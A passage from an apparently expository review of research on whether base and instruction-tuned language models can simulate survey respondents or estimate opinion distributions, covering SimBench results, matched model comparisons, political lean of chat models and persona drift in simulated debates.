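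For estimation, the prompts listed the answer options. The tuned models returned a list of percentages, and the researchers used one reply, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. The base models completed a half-written line that introduced an estimated distribution. Their completions varied more, so the researchers averaged several. Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned model from Anthropic, supplied estimates for comparison.

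The table gives the average error over the seven conditions. Lower is better.

| Model | Estimation: total variation | Estimation: Wasserstein | Emulation: total variation | Emulation: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
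| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tuned | 0.142 | 0.267 | – | – |
| Uniform baseline | 0.271 | 0.582 | – | – |

Three pairs of base and tuned models, compared under seven conditions, give 21 comparisons. In emulation, the base model did better in all 21 on both measures. In estimation, the tuned model did better in 14 on total variation distance and 16 on Wasserstein distance, and more than half of its losses came from the smallest pair.

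Neither the base nor the instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave better estimates than the uniform baseline on average, yet the base version had the lowest emulation error of any model tested. This is hard to explain if emulation and estimation draw on a single skill. Increasing the size to 32 billion parameters also improved both versions' estimates but made the base version's emulation slightly worse.

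The base models' estimates beat the uniform baseline on total variation distance in 15 of 21 comparisons, compared with 16 for the tuned models. Much of the information about public opinion seems to be in the network before tuning, and tuning may mostly make it easier to extract as a list of numbers.

When tuned models answered as respondents, they gave similar replies to the same question. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how many two-word sequences pairs of these replies shared in their first 25 words. The average overlap was 14 to 24 percent for tuned models and 1 to 2 percent for base models, even though the tuned models ran at a raised temperature. Tuned models answering as respondents never beat the uniform baseline on total variation distance.

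### Are the base models' answers close to random?

Base models may look representative only because they spread their answers almost evenly, and any claim that they simulate opinion better than instruction-tuned models has to address this objection. Free-text replies avoid the bias toward particular answer letters, but once sorted into answer categories, they might still carry little information about the public.

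Base models beat the uniform baseline in 20 of 21 cases on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation distance. The one loss on Wasserstein distance was very close, with Qwen3 as a very conservative person scoring 0.503 against the baseline's 0.498.

| Emulation error (total variation) | Democrats | Very liberal | Republicans | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.284 |
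| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.276 | 0.270 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.260 | 0.281 | 0.299 | 0.284 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.325 | 0.343 | 0.250 | 0.235 |

The baseline gives every option 25 percent, and its errors are larger for Democrats than for Republicans. A model that answered almost evenly would show the same pattern, but all three base models did better on Democrats, so their answers are not just an even spread. For Republicans and very conservative people, however, the baseline had a lower total variation distance than the models. This may be because the base models' answers on economic questions lean Democratic whichever persona they play, though the study doesn't test this.

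Sampling noise puts the base models at a slight disadvantage. With about 80 usable answers per question, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 0.07 on a question that splits 40/30/20/10, while the uniform baseline has no such noise. Two of the ten losses were by 0.005 or less, so the count of 11 wins out of 21 probably understates the base models' performance slightly.

However, winning nearly every comparison on Wasserstein distance may make them look more accurate than they are. The uniform baseline puts half its weight on the two extreme options. When people avoid the extremes, a fixed distribution that favors the middle options can beat this baseline on Wasserstein distance, even though it contains no more information about the question. The judge was also told not to infer a stronger answer than the reply stated, which may have helped by tending to move vague replies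 towards moderate options.

### Do the simulated groups differ in the right way?

The differences between groups are better evidence against randomness. For each of the 15 pairs among the six described groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups' human answers and the distance between the model's answers for those groups. They then checked whether the two sets of distances ranked the pairs in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

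The correlations for the base models were 0.75 (Qwen3), 0.68 (Olmo 7B) and 0.61 (Olmo 32B), compared with 0.54, 0.35 and 0.59 for the corresponding tuned models. The groups played by base models differed from each other about 70 percent as much as the human groups did, while the groups played by tuned models differed about twice as much as the human groups.

A model that answered at random would place the groups in the human order only by chance, so this result does answer the objection. But the evidence is weaker than the p-values (all below 0.02 for base models) imply, because the 15 distances come from only six groups and so aren't independent. Also, four of those groups are political, and a model could get much of the order right just by putting liberals near Democrats and far from conservatives.

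For the Olmo 32B pair, the two correlations are almost the same, so tuning changed the size of the differences but barely changed their order. The 70 percent figure is probably too high, because two samples of 80 answers drawn from identical opinions would typically differ by about 0.10, and this noise adds to every distance between simulated groups. The base models may therefore flatten real differences more than the figure indicates.

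### How far the result carries

All 59 questions are about economics, where American opinion closely follows party lines. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that questions on less partisan topics would show whether base models capture anything beyond political identity. The poll is also from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the error may reflect real changes in opinion.

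The judge model is another source of error. The researchers measured its agreement with one human coder, a member of their own team, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 overall and 0.72 for the replies that both labeled usable. This is decent agreement, but many of the gaps between base models and the uniform baseline are only a few hundredths, and a judge that consistently chooses certain options too often could produce gaps of that size. Such a bias is much less likely to have produced the gap between base and tuned emulation, which averaged at least 0.12 for every pair.

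Prompt wording is harder to dismiss as an explanation, and it might account for some of the lost variety. An instruction to give "the response" that a Democrat would give suggests that the model should give the typical Democrat's answer, whereas an interview transcript doesn't suggest this. In the condition without a persona, the tuned model was instructed to give responses reflecting the full range of American opinion, although each run was supposed to produce one participant's answer.

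Giving base and tuned models the same prompt doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because a researcher always compares a model together with a prompt, and a prompt that suits one kind of model may handicap the other. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) tested six matched pairs by having each model complete sentences in which a person with a stated identity likes, dislikes or is neutral about some group. With identical prompts, about 40 percent of the tuned models' replies moralized about the opinion, against about 1 percent of the base models'. The tuned models also often commented as an AI assistant. Instructing them not to do so reduced these comments from about two-thirds of replies to almost a quarter, but refusals became more common.

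Each persona in the emulation test also had only one trait. Silicon sampling normally uses many varied backstories, which could supply some of the variety that tuned models lack. This may not help much. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a total variation distance of 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 varied personas and 0.22 when it described the distribution directly. The paper adds that base models aren't reliable samplers either.

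The largest base model in the comparison has 32 billion parameters, and outsiders can't run the same test on frontier base models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the best estimates by a wide margin, so estimation clearly benefits from more capable models, but the study gives little reason to assume that emulation does too.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model may play every respondent through a single Assistant character. They acknowledge that their results fit a simpler explanation equally well, in which tuning just makes the output less random.

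### Describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it

Grief-Albert and colleagues took their estimation method from Meister and colleagues, who had already found that tuned models describe opinion distributions better than they sample from them. The earlier benchmark covered five tuned models and three sets of questions:

- 100 contentious Pew questions, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people
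- 100 questions from international surveys on which countries disagree strongly
- 235 books, for which 346 people had rated how likely they were to read each one

The prompt named the group and, in one of two conditions, also gave the group's real answer distributions on five similar questions. The model either stated the distribution as percentages or wrote a sequence of 30 answers. The table shows the average total variation distance for each method. The last column shows what Meister and colleagues call the knowledge-to-simulation gap, the percentage by which the error grows when the model writes a sequence instead of stating the distribution.

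| Model | Stated distribution | Sequence of 30 answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |

Part of this gap is sampling noise, which alone produces an error of about 0.115 with 30 answers. If that noise is independent of the model's other errors, drawing 30 answers from GPT-3.5's stated distribution would raise its error from 0.291 to roughly 0.31, which accounts for most of its gap. The same calculation raises Opus's error only from 0.226 to about 0.25, far below the observed 0.325, so Opus does seem to have trouble producing answers in the proportions it can state.

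When a model writes 30 answers in one reply, it can balance each answer against the earlier ones, so this isn't quite emulation. First-token probabilities are closer, since they give the chance of each answer in a single run. All three models that Meister and colleagues could test this way did worse than the uniform baseline, with errors between 0.455 and 0.550, compared with 0.363 for the baseline.

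Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273. This suggests that its probabilities were highest for roughly the right options but far too concentrated on them. But the researchers found the best temperature using the real poll answers, which someone simulating a new poll wouldn't have. For Llama 3, even the best temperature helped only slightly.

A good stated distribution isn't necessarily accurate enough to replace a poll. On the Pew and book questions, crowd workers who guessed how a group would answer had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions. Meister and colleagues are unimpressed, which is reasonable because no one would accept a survey in which the participants guessed what other people think.

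The benchmark had no base models, but the matched pairs of base and tuned models make it more plausible that tuning causes the gap. Measured by total variation distance, the tuned models' emulation error was 1.3 to 2.3 times their estimation error. For the base models, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.2.

*Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for stated distributions across 15 models and three surveys. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, five of the models averaged 80 when they stated a distribution without a persona and 64 when the researchers sampled their answers. The size of this gap is misleading because the researchers drew only five answers per question, too few to reproduce most opinion distributions even if the model samples perfectly.

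### Which disagreements the distinction explains

Several older results fit this distinction. *Out of One, Many* had a base model answer as individual voters and reported success. Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT, a tuned model, answer as individual respondents and found too little variety in its answers. Santurkar and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to each answer and never asked for an estimate of the poll result, so one would expect the base model davinci to lead.

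The distinction also helps explain why one benchmark appears to favor tuned models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human choices and judgments and tested 45 models. A model's score is the percentage of the uniform baseline's error that it removes, so 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than the baseline. The best base model scored 15.9, and the best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3, and the tuned version scored 27.6.

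Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models for percentages. They chose the method they considered most suitable for each kind of model, which is sensible if the goal is to get the best prediction from each. The benchmark therefore compares tuned models as estimators with base models as respondents, and doesn't show which kind is better at answering as a respondent. Even so, the base versions of OLMo 2 beat their tuned versions at 7 and 13 billion parameters.

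Kambhatla and colleagues also found an exception among small models. They asked the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B to state the distribution of answers, so both were estimating. The tuned version's estimates were less accurate on two of the three surveys and more accurate only on the World Values Survey. The distinction between answering and estimating doesn't explain this exception. Together with the poor estimates from Olmo 3 7B, it suggests that tuning improves estimation only in models above a certain size, but two small models from the same developer are weak evidence for a threshold.

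The census results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't fit either. They read letter probabilities from both base and tuned models, and only the large tuned models came noticeably closer to the population. If base models were better respondents in every format, they should have come closer instead. The lettered format is a more likely explanation. When Grief-Albert and colleagues tried first-token probabilities on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the base version did better than the tuned one at every size, but at 14 billion parameters its error was close to the uniform baseline's. They suspect that this base model had a stronger preference for certain positions in the list. In free text, the same model's average Wasserstein error was clearly below the baseline's. Ma, Cao and colleagues, in *Too Open for Opinion?*, argue more generally that simulations should use free text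 because that is what language models generate.

In a second experiment, Lyman and colleagues had their models answer as 1,322 real survey respondents, each giving four words for Democrats and four for Republicans. This is emulation, but base models didn't do better on every measure. Tuned models mentioned social groups about as often as people do, and how clearly their lists revealed the writer's party was usually closer to the human level. But they matched people less well in how extreme their words were, and they largely removed the difference in how negatively people describe the two parties. These measures concern the content of the answers more than their spread, and tuning could improve one while damaging the other.

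Tuned models have also succeeded in the role of respondents. Lyman and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and colleagues in which results from samples simulated with GPT-4 correlated at 0.85 with the results of 476 experimental treatments. This is consistent with the failure of tuned models at emulation, because an experiment usually compares average responses, and a simulation can get the averages right even when its responses vary far too little.

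The choice of method within each task is also unsettled. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues used 32 million simulated answers to compare eight ways of getting a closed-ended survey answer from a model, and they observe that the field has no standard practice yet. Two studies that both have a model answer as a respondent can still differ in whether the model sees the answer options, and in whether it writes a sentence or only supplies the probability of a letter.

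## On which questions does tuning help, and on which does it hurt?

Tuning seems to help a model predict a population's answers when most people agree, and to hurt when people are divided. This is the main finding of SimBench, a benchmark Hu and colleagues assembled from 20 datasets. Its questions go well beyond opinion polls. People from more than 130 countries chose between gambles, rated jokes, decided whom a self-driving car should save, described their own personalities and answered general knowledge questions.

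The benchmark has 7,167 test cases about broad populations, such as American crowd workers or the users of a joke website, and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The prompt describes the model as a group of people with these characteristics.

### The score

The SimBench score compares a model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of the uniform baseline:

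score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / baseline's distance)

Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 and a model forecasts 50/25/15/10. The differences are 10, 5, 5 and 0 points, so the model's distance is 0.1. The uniform baseline's distance is 0.2, and the score is 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.2) = 50. A forecast worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because it divides by the baseline's distance, which is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the baseline's average distance over the dataset rather than its distance on each question. This fix is sensible, but it affects how to interpret the main finding.

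Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.191, so about a fifth of its answers would have to move to another option to match them. The uniform baseline's average distance was 0.348. The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored 15.90. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

### Tuning helps large models and hurts small ones

The full results include 13 pairs of a base model and its final tuned version.

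| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
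| Gemma 3 27B | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |

All five tuned models in the table with up to 8 billion parameters scored below their base versions, and all the larger ones except OLMo 2 13B scored above theirs. Hu and colleagues report that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of model size for both base and tuned models. The rise is much steeper for tuned models. Between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the base versions of Qwen2.5 gained less than 5 points and the tuned versions almost 40.

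The intermediate versions of OLMo 2 show that preference tuning doesn't always lower the score. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 13.83 to −20.54 after training on example answers, then rose to 9.42 after preference tuning with DPO. Over the same two stages, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 15.90 to 11.28 and then to 19.80. Only the smallest model fell at both stages, from 2.56 to −11.36 and then to −19.62.

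Broad knowledge seems to matter a lot. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but only at 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Extra reasoning before the answer didn't help. Eight models is a small sample, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this pattern is what we would expect if SimBench scores depend mainly on knowing facts about populations.

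### Consensus and disagreement

Hu and colleagues subtracted the base model's score from the tuned model's on each question for 13 pairs of base and tuned models. They sorted the differences into 25 bins by the normalized entropy of the human answers, which measures how much people disagreed, and averaged each bin. Tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on the questions where people agreed most. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement rose (r = −0.942) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered scores.

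An entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24 on a two-option question, or 55/25/15/5 on a four-option one. The 40/30/20/10 question has an entropy of 0.92, so it is in the range where base models do better on average.

The correlation of −0.942 describes the 25 averages, not individual questions, and averaging removes most of the variation. Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on about 208,000 combinations of a model and a question, with a separate baseline for each dataset and each model. As human entropy rises from 0 to 1, base models' error falls by 0.25 and tuned models' error rises by 0.10. The whole regression explains only 17 percent of the variation in error, so human disagreement is a poor predictor of a model's error on a particular question.

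The crossing point also differs between models. According to the regression's coefficients, the tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B has a smaller error than the base version up to an entropy of 0.82. The crossing point is 0.86 for Llama 3.1 70B and only 0.67 for OLMo 2 13B. A researcher who used 0.8 as a general rule would choose the less accurate version of some models on many questions.

Some of the consensus in SimBench is also agreement about facts. In one dataset, people judge whether Emily Dickinson is a famous poet, and in another they choose between two gambles, one of which may be plainly better. A model that gives the right answer will do well on such questions even if it can't predict how people differ. The regression partly corrects for this by using a separate baseline for each dataset, and the slopes are still opposite, so the mix of datasets can't be the whole explanation.

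### Would a model that knows nothing show the same pattern?

A model that always gave every option equal probability would also score better on divided questions. Suppose the uniform baseline's average distance on a dataset is 0.335, as it is across SimBench's broad populations. On a question that splits 40/30/20/10, the model would be off by 0.2 and score about 40. On one that splits 90/5/3/2, the same answer would be off by 0.65 and score about −94.

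Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their answers almost evenly once the effect of option order is removed. If the base models in SimBench do something similar, they will beat their tuned versions on divided questions even though their answers don't reflect which questions divide people. Hu and colleagues describe no averaging over option orders, so a preference for certain answer letters may also have affected the base models' answers.

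The best base model removes a decent share of the uniform baseline's error, so base models are not simply uniform. But Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.21, and none of the 16 ordinary base models scored above 15.90. On Pew questions where people split perfectly evenly, the regression predicts a smaller error for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B (about 0.14) than for the tuned version (about 0.20). The uniform baseline's error on these questions is zero by definition, so someone who knew that the public was evenly split would do better to use neither model.

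The published analysis compares base models with tuned ones at each level of entropy. This can't show whether base models predict public disagreement or just spread their answers out regardless of the question. It would be more useful to compare base models with the uniform baseline on questions where opinion is divided, but not evenly.

### What the mediation analysis can show

Hu and colleagues tried to explain why the best scores belong to tuned models even though tuning narrows a model's answers. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Here the cause is tuning, the intermediate variable is the normalized entropy of the model's answers, and the outcome is the SimBench score.

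Two regressions split tuning's effect on the score into an indirect effect, through lower entropy, and a direct effect. In the first, tuning lowered the entropy of a model's answers by 0.11. In the second, which held tuning constant, raising entropy from 0 to 1 was associated with a score 15.60 points higher. Multiplying the two unrounded coefficients gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. The second regression also gave the direct effect of tuning with entropy held constant, which was +6.46 points, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

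Both regressions control for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of the human answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that tuning has a large benefit, probably from better instruction following, and a smaller cost from less varied answers. Their results don't establish this, though it may well be right.

The 15.60 is only an association, because nobody varied the entropy of the models' answers experimentally. Anything that affects both the entropy and the accuracy of a model's answers could distort it. Model size is an obvious candidate, because the controls include the model's family but not its size. The small p-values don't rule out such distortion, since they only account for chance.

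The analysis also uses a single slope for the benefit of entropy, although the main finding implies that more spread should help when people disagree and hurt when they agree. The −1.74 is therefore an average over SimBench's mix of questions. A benchmark with more divided questions could show a much larger loss, and one with more consensus could even show a gain.

A better test would vary only the spread of one model's answers. Meister and colleagues effectively did this by adjusting GPT-4's temperature, though only for first-token probabilities.

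### Tuned models state percentages, base models choose letters

Tuning and the method of questioning changed together, because only the tuned models worked as estimators. This is the largest problem with interpreting the result causally, since the "direct effect" of +6.46 includes any gain from letting a model state a distribution.

Hu and colleagues defend the choice in an appendix that compares both methods on several tuned models. Stated percentages scored better for every model, often by a wide margin, and many of the scores from letter probabilities were far below zero.

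This doesn't help show what tuning does, because the same appendix suggests that the result can reverse depending on the method. If letter probabilities were used for both the base and tuned models, the base models would often have won easily.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) illustrates how much the method alone can matter. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, models that stated a distribution came within 0.011 to 0.023 of a group's real answers on the paper's measure. When they gave single answers, the error was 0.056 to 0.090. The gap was wider on the World Values Survey, where the error was about 0.04 for stated distributions and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers.

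The appendix doesn't include base models that state percentages. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked both base and tuned models for percentages, and their average errors can be converted to SimBench's scale. On that scale, tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score from about 13 to 21 points and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's from about 18 to 32, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's from −3 to −5. The two gains are as large as many in SimBench, so the method of questioning probably doesn't explain all of tuning's benefit in larger models.

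No one has yet shown that the tradeoff between consensus and disagreement also holds when all the models' answers are collected the same way. Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers fine-tuned on psychology experiments, does better as human disagreement rises, just as base models do. But Hu and colleagues class it as a base model, which would mean that its answers also came from letter probabilities. In that case, Centaur's results can't show whether the pattern comes from the training or the method.

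Hu and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to preference tuning, which rewards a model for concentrating on the answers that raters like best. This would explain why a tuned model keeps giving the same reply, but not why it states distributions that are too narrow for divided questions. A list of percentages is a single reply, so a model could write the same list every time and still spread the percentages evenly across the answers.

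### Difficult subjects

Even the five best models, all tuned, did worse than the uniform baseline on some datasets. Hu and colleagues name joke ratings, dilemmas about self-driving cars, and a test of Machiavellianism, the view that manipulation is acceptable if it works. One item is the advice never to reveal your real reasons unless it is useful.

The sample is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, though the people who took the test were visitors to a personality quiz website and may be unusual. Visitors to the same site supplied the data for a Big Five personality test and a general knowledge test, which have some of the lowest errors in the regression. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on the site's test of right-wing authoritarianism, so models can also do well on the site's less flattering questions.

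Beliefs in conspiracy theories are also hard to predict. In the regression, which controls for the model and the level of human disagreement, the error on these questions is 0.084 higher than on Pew's opinion questions. But the dataset has only nine questions, so it is weak evidence about conspiracy beliefs in general.

A model can get a negative score even when its error is small. If people split almost evenly on questions throughout a dataset, the uniform baseline is already close to their answers, so a slightly inaccurate model can do worse than the baseline. A model that is off by 0.15 scores −50 if the average baseline distance is 0.1, but 57 if it is 0.35.

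The best models scored about 60 on the Pew questions. Hu and colleagues argue that models haven't memorised the results, because most of the source data is in specialised files and a model that had memorised the results would score closer to 100. A score of 60 rules out perfect recall, but a model could still reach it by partly recalling published poll results.

### Difficult groups

The five models also did worse when the prompt asked about one group instead of the whole population. On the same questions, the average loss ranged from 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The losses by type of group were very uneven:

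| Group defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Hu and colleagues regard these losses as an upper bound because they chose questions on which groups differ strongly. The order may also depend on how much each group differs from the population as a whole. A model that ignored the group named in the prompt would lose little on men and women if they answer much like everyone else, but a lot on very religious people if they answer differently. The table therefore can't show whether a model misunderstands religious people or gives too little weight to any description.

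It also can't show whether tuning is to blame, because it has no base models. The average distances for the group questions suggest that tuning helps overall, at least for estimation. Qwen2.5-72B's average distance from the human answers was 0.300 before tuning and 0.246 after, and the uniform baseline's was 0.362.

### Newer models

The newest models in SimBench date from the first half of 2025. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as an estimator on questions from a Pew poll, where it would score about 48 on SimBench's scale. That is higher than 40.80, but it doesn't show progress, because the older models had already reached about 60 on Pew questions.

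Newer models don't look better as respondents. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) simulated 4,277 participants in 15 social science studies. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all matched the spread of human answers worse than the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In one study, each of the three gave identical answers throughout a pair of experimental conditions. The paper calls the Qwen model a base model only because the paper's own training started from it, so this is not a comparison of base and tuned models in the usual sense. The result suggests that the benefit of scale on SimBench doesn't carry over to emulation.

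*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found the same narrowness in a preregistered test. Across 22 questions, the variance of the simulated answers averaged 0.06, compared with 0.10 for human answers. The simulated distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the human one on only two questions.

*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) cites the SimBench tradeoff as evidence that tuning damages the simulation of "diverse edge cases". This stretches the finding, because every answer to a high-entropy question is common. SimBench measures how well models predict this ordinary disagreement, and a model could do that well but still be bad at simulating a person with rare opinions.

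## Towards whose views do tuned models pull the people they play?

A simulated public can have the right average even if its answers vary too little. That average depends partly on the model's default, the position it takes when the prompt describes no respondent. If the default also affects the model's answers when it plays a persona, every simulated group will end up too close to it, and pooling the groups won't correct the error.

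### The default of early chatbots

Researchers began giving ChatGPT political quizzes soon after its release, and its answers put it on the left. In January 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte described its orientation as pro-environmental and left-libertarian. They had told the model to reply only with one of four levels of agreement. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which compares such studies, gives their result as about −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social axis of the Political Compass, an online quiz whose axes run from −10 to 10. *Personality testing of large language models* reports that the result held when the three researchers changed the order, formality or language of the prompts.

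*The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 24 chat models 11 political tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Most of the other tests also put them left of centre. The clear exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist.

Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and their scores did not lean left. Rozado rightly calls these results inconclusive, so they don't establish that tuning creates the lean. The base models' answers were barely usable. On average, 42 percent of their replies contained no valid answer, compared with 11 percent for the chat models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the test's options, then checked a sample by hand and agreed with it on 93 percent of the chat models' replies but only 56 percent of the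 base models'. Random answers average out near the centre of a quiz, so an incoherent model can get the same score as a moderate one.

A quiz score also doesn't show how far a model is from the public, because the quiz's designer chose where to put zero. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) instead compared ChatGPT with respondents to the European Social Survey. ChatGPT placed itself on a left-right scale and answered 16 questions on the environment, civil rights, inequality and the size of government. Its answers were further left than where it placed itself, and clearly away from the centre.

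### A lean, a neutral stance or a refusal?

Whether a current model appears neutral or left-leaning depends on how the researcher asks. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT says it has no politics when a user asks directly. In Rozado's tests, GPT-4 gave no valid answer about a third of the time, mostly for this reason. But the 2025 paper also cites an experiment in which models' sentence completions leaned left even when the prompt named an ideology. It cites a survey, too, in which people preferred neutral answers but perceived a left slant in the ones they read.

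*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) examined responses in real political conversations, and three other language models voted on whether each response was liberal or conservative. Most models were neutral by default but gave more liberal responses than conservative ones overall. On subjects such as racial equality, economic inequality and environmental policy, the framing was almost unanimously liberal. The judging models may share this liberal lean. If so, they probably classed some mildly liberal responses as neutral, which would understate the lean.

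*PoliticsBench*, published in March 2026, tested eight models in 20 multi-turn role-play scenarios. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of the models averaged between 19 and 39, and their scores barely moved during a scenario. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

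In the political conversations, Grok was moderate on average only because its strongly conservative positions on security and national strength cancelled out its strongly liberal positions on social justice. A researcher who picked Grok as a balanced starting point for a simulation would get wrong answers on both kinds of question.

A neutral default is a sensible goal for an assistant, but it can cause its own errors in a simulation because committed partisans don't give balanced answers. A persona prompt that asks for one answer to a poll question also leaves little room for disclaimers, so the lean that appears under forced choice is more relevant to silicon sampling.

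### Simulated partisans drift towards the default

A model's default views do affect the personas it plays, at least in conversation. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had GPT-3.5 play Republicans and Democrats in debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, chosen as the most divisive issues in a 2023 Pew survey. The model wrote backstories for 40 characters from each party, each stating the character's position on all four issues.

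A third participant, the default agent, was told only "You are an American". Every agent rated the severity of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation and averaged the results of 40 debates on each topic.

The default agent held its position while the partisan agents moved towards it, mostly in the first round. On guns, racism and climate change, the default agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republican agents gave up much of their original position. On illegal immigration, it favored neither party, and both sides moved towards the middle.

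The drift continued when the researchers removed the default agent from the debate, so persuasion by that agent can't be the whole explanation. A general tendency to compromise is a better explanation, but it should move both parties' agents about equally, and the Republican agents moved much more on the topics where the default agent leaned Democratic.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also had simulated Republicans debate each other. These agents became more moderate, even though they had nobody from the other party to compromise with, and Democrats paired with Democrats did much the same. People, by contrast, tend to become more polarized after discussing policy with their own side, as Labour and Conservative supporters did in an English experiment the paper cites. Still, the same-party debates are weaker evidence than the mixed ones for a pull towards the model's default, because any tendency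 to soften strong opinions would produce the same result.

The researchers then changed the default agent by training its underlying model, Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a Republican agent's answers. They asked the Republican agent 100 political questions and collected 20 replies to each, which gave them 2,000 training examples. In the debate on racism, the default agent's final severity rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters they trained. Adding a round of direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered it to 0.4. When they repeated the debates with the original backstories, the partisans' ratings shifted in the same direction as the default agent's.

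This experiment shows that changing the underlying model can change a persona's answers even when the persona has a detailed backstory, so the same simulated electorate may give different results on two different models. It doesn't quite prove that the default pulls on the personas. Training a model on Republican answers could shift its answers under any prompt, so the default and the personas may have moved separately.

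*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) raises the problem that the agents rated their own attitudes, and proposes using a separate judge model. If a numerical rating question brings out the model's default views more strongly than a debate does, the agents' arguments may have stayed closer to their characters than the ratings suggest.

The study also can't show that tuning causes the drift, because it did not compare a model before and after tuning. Taubenfeld and colleagues use "base model" to mean whatever model an agent runs on, and their main experiments used an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5.

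### Simulated skeptics accept the facts

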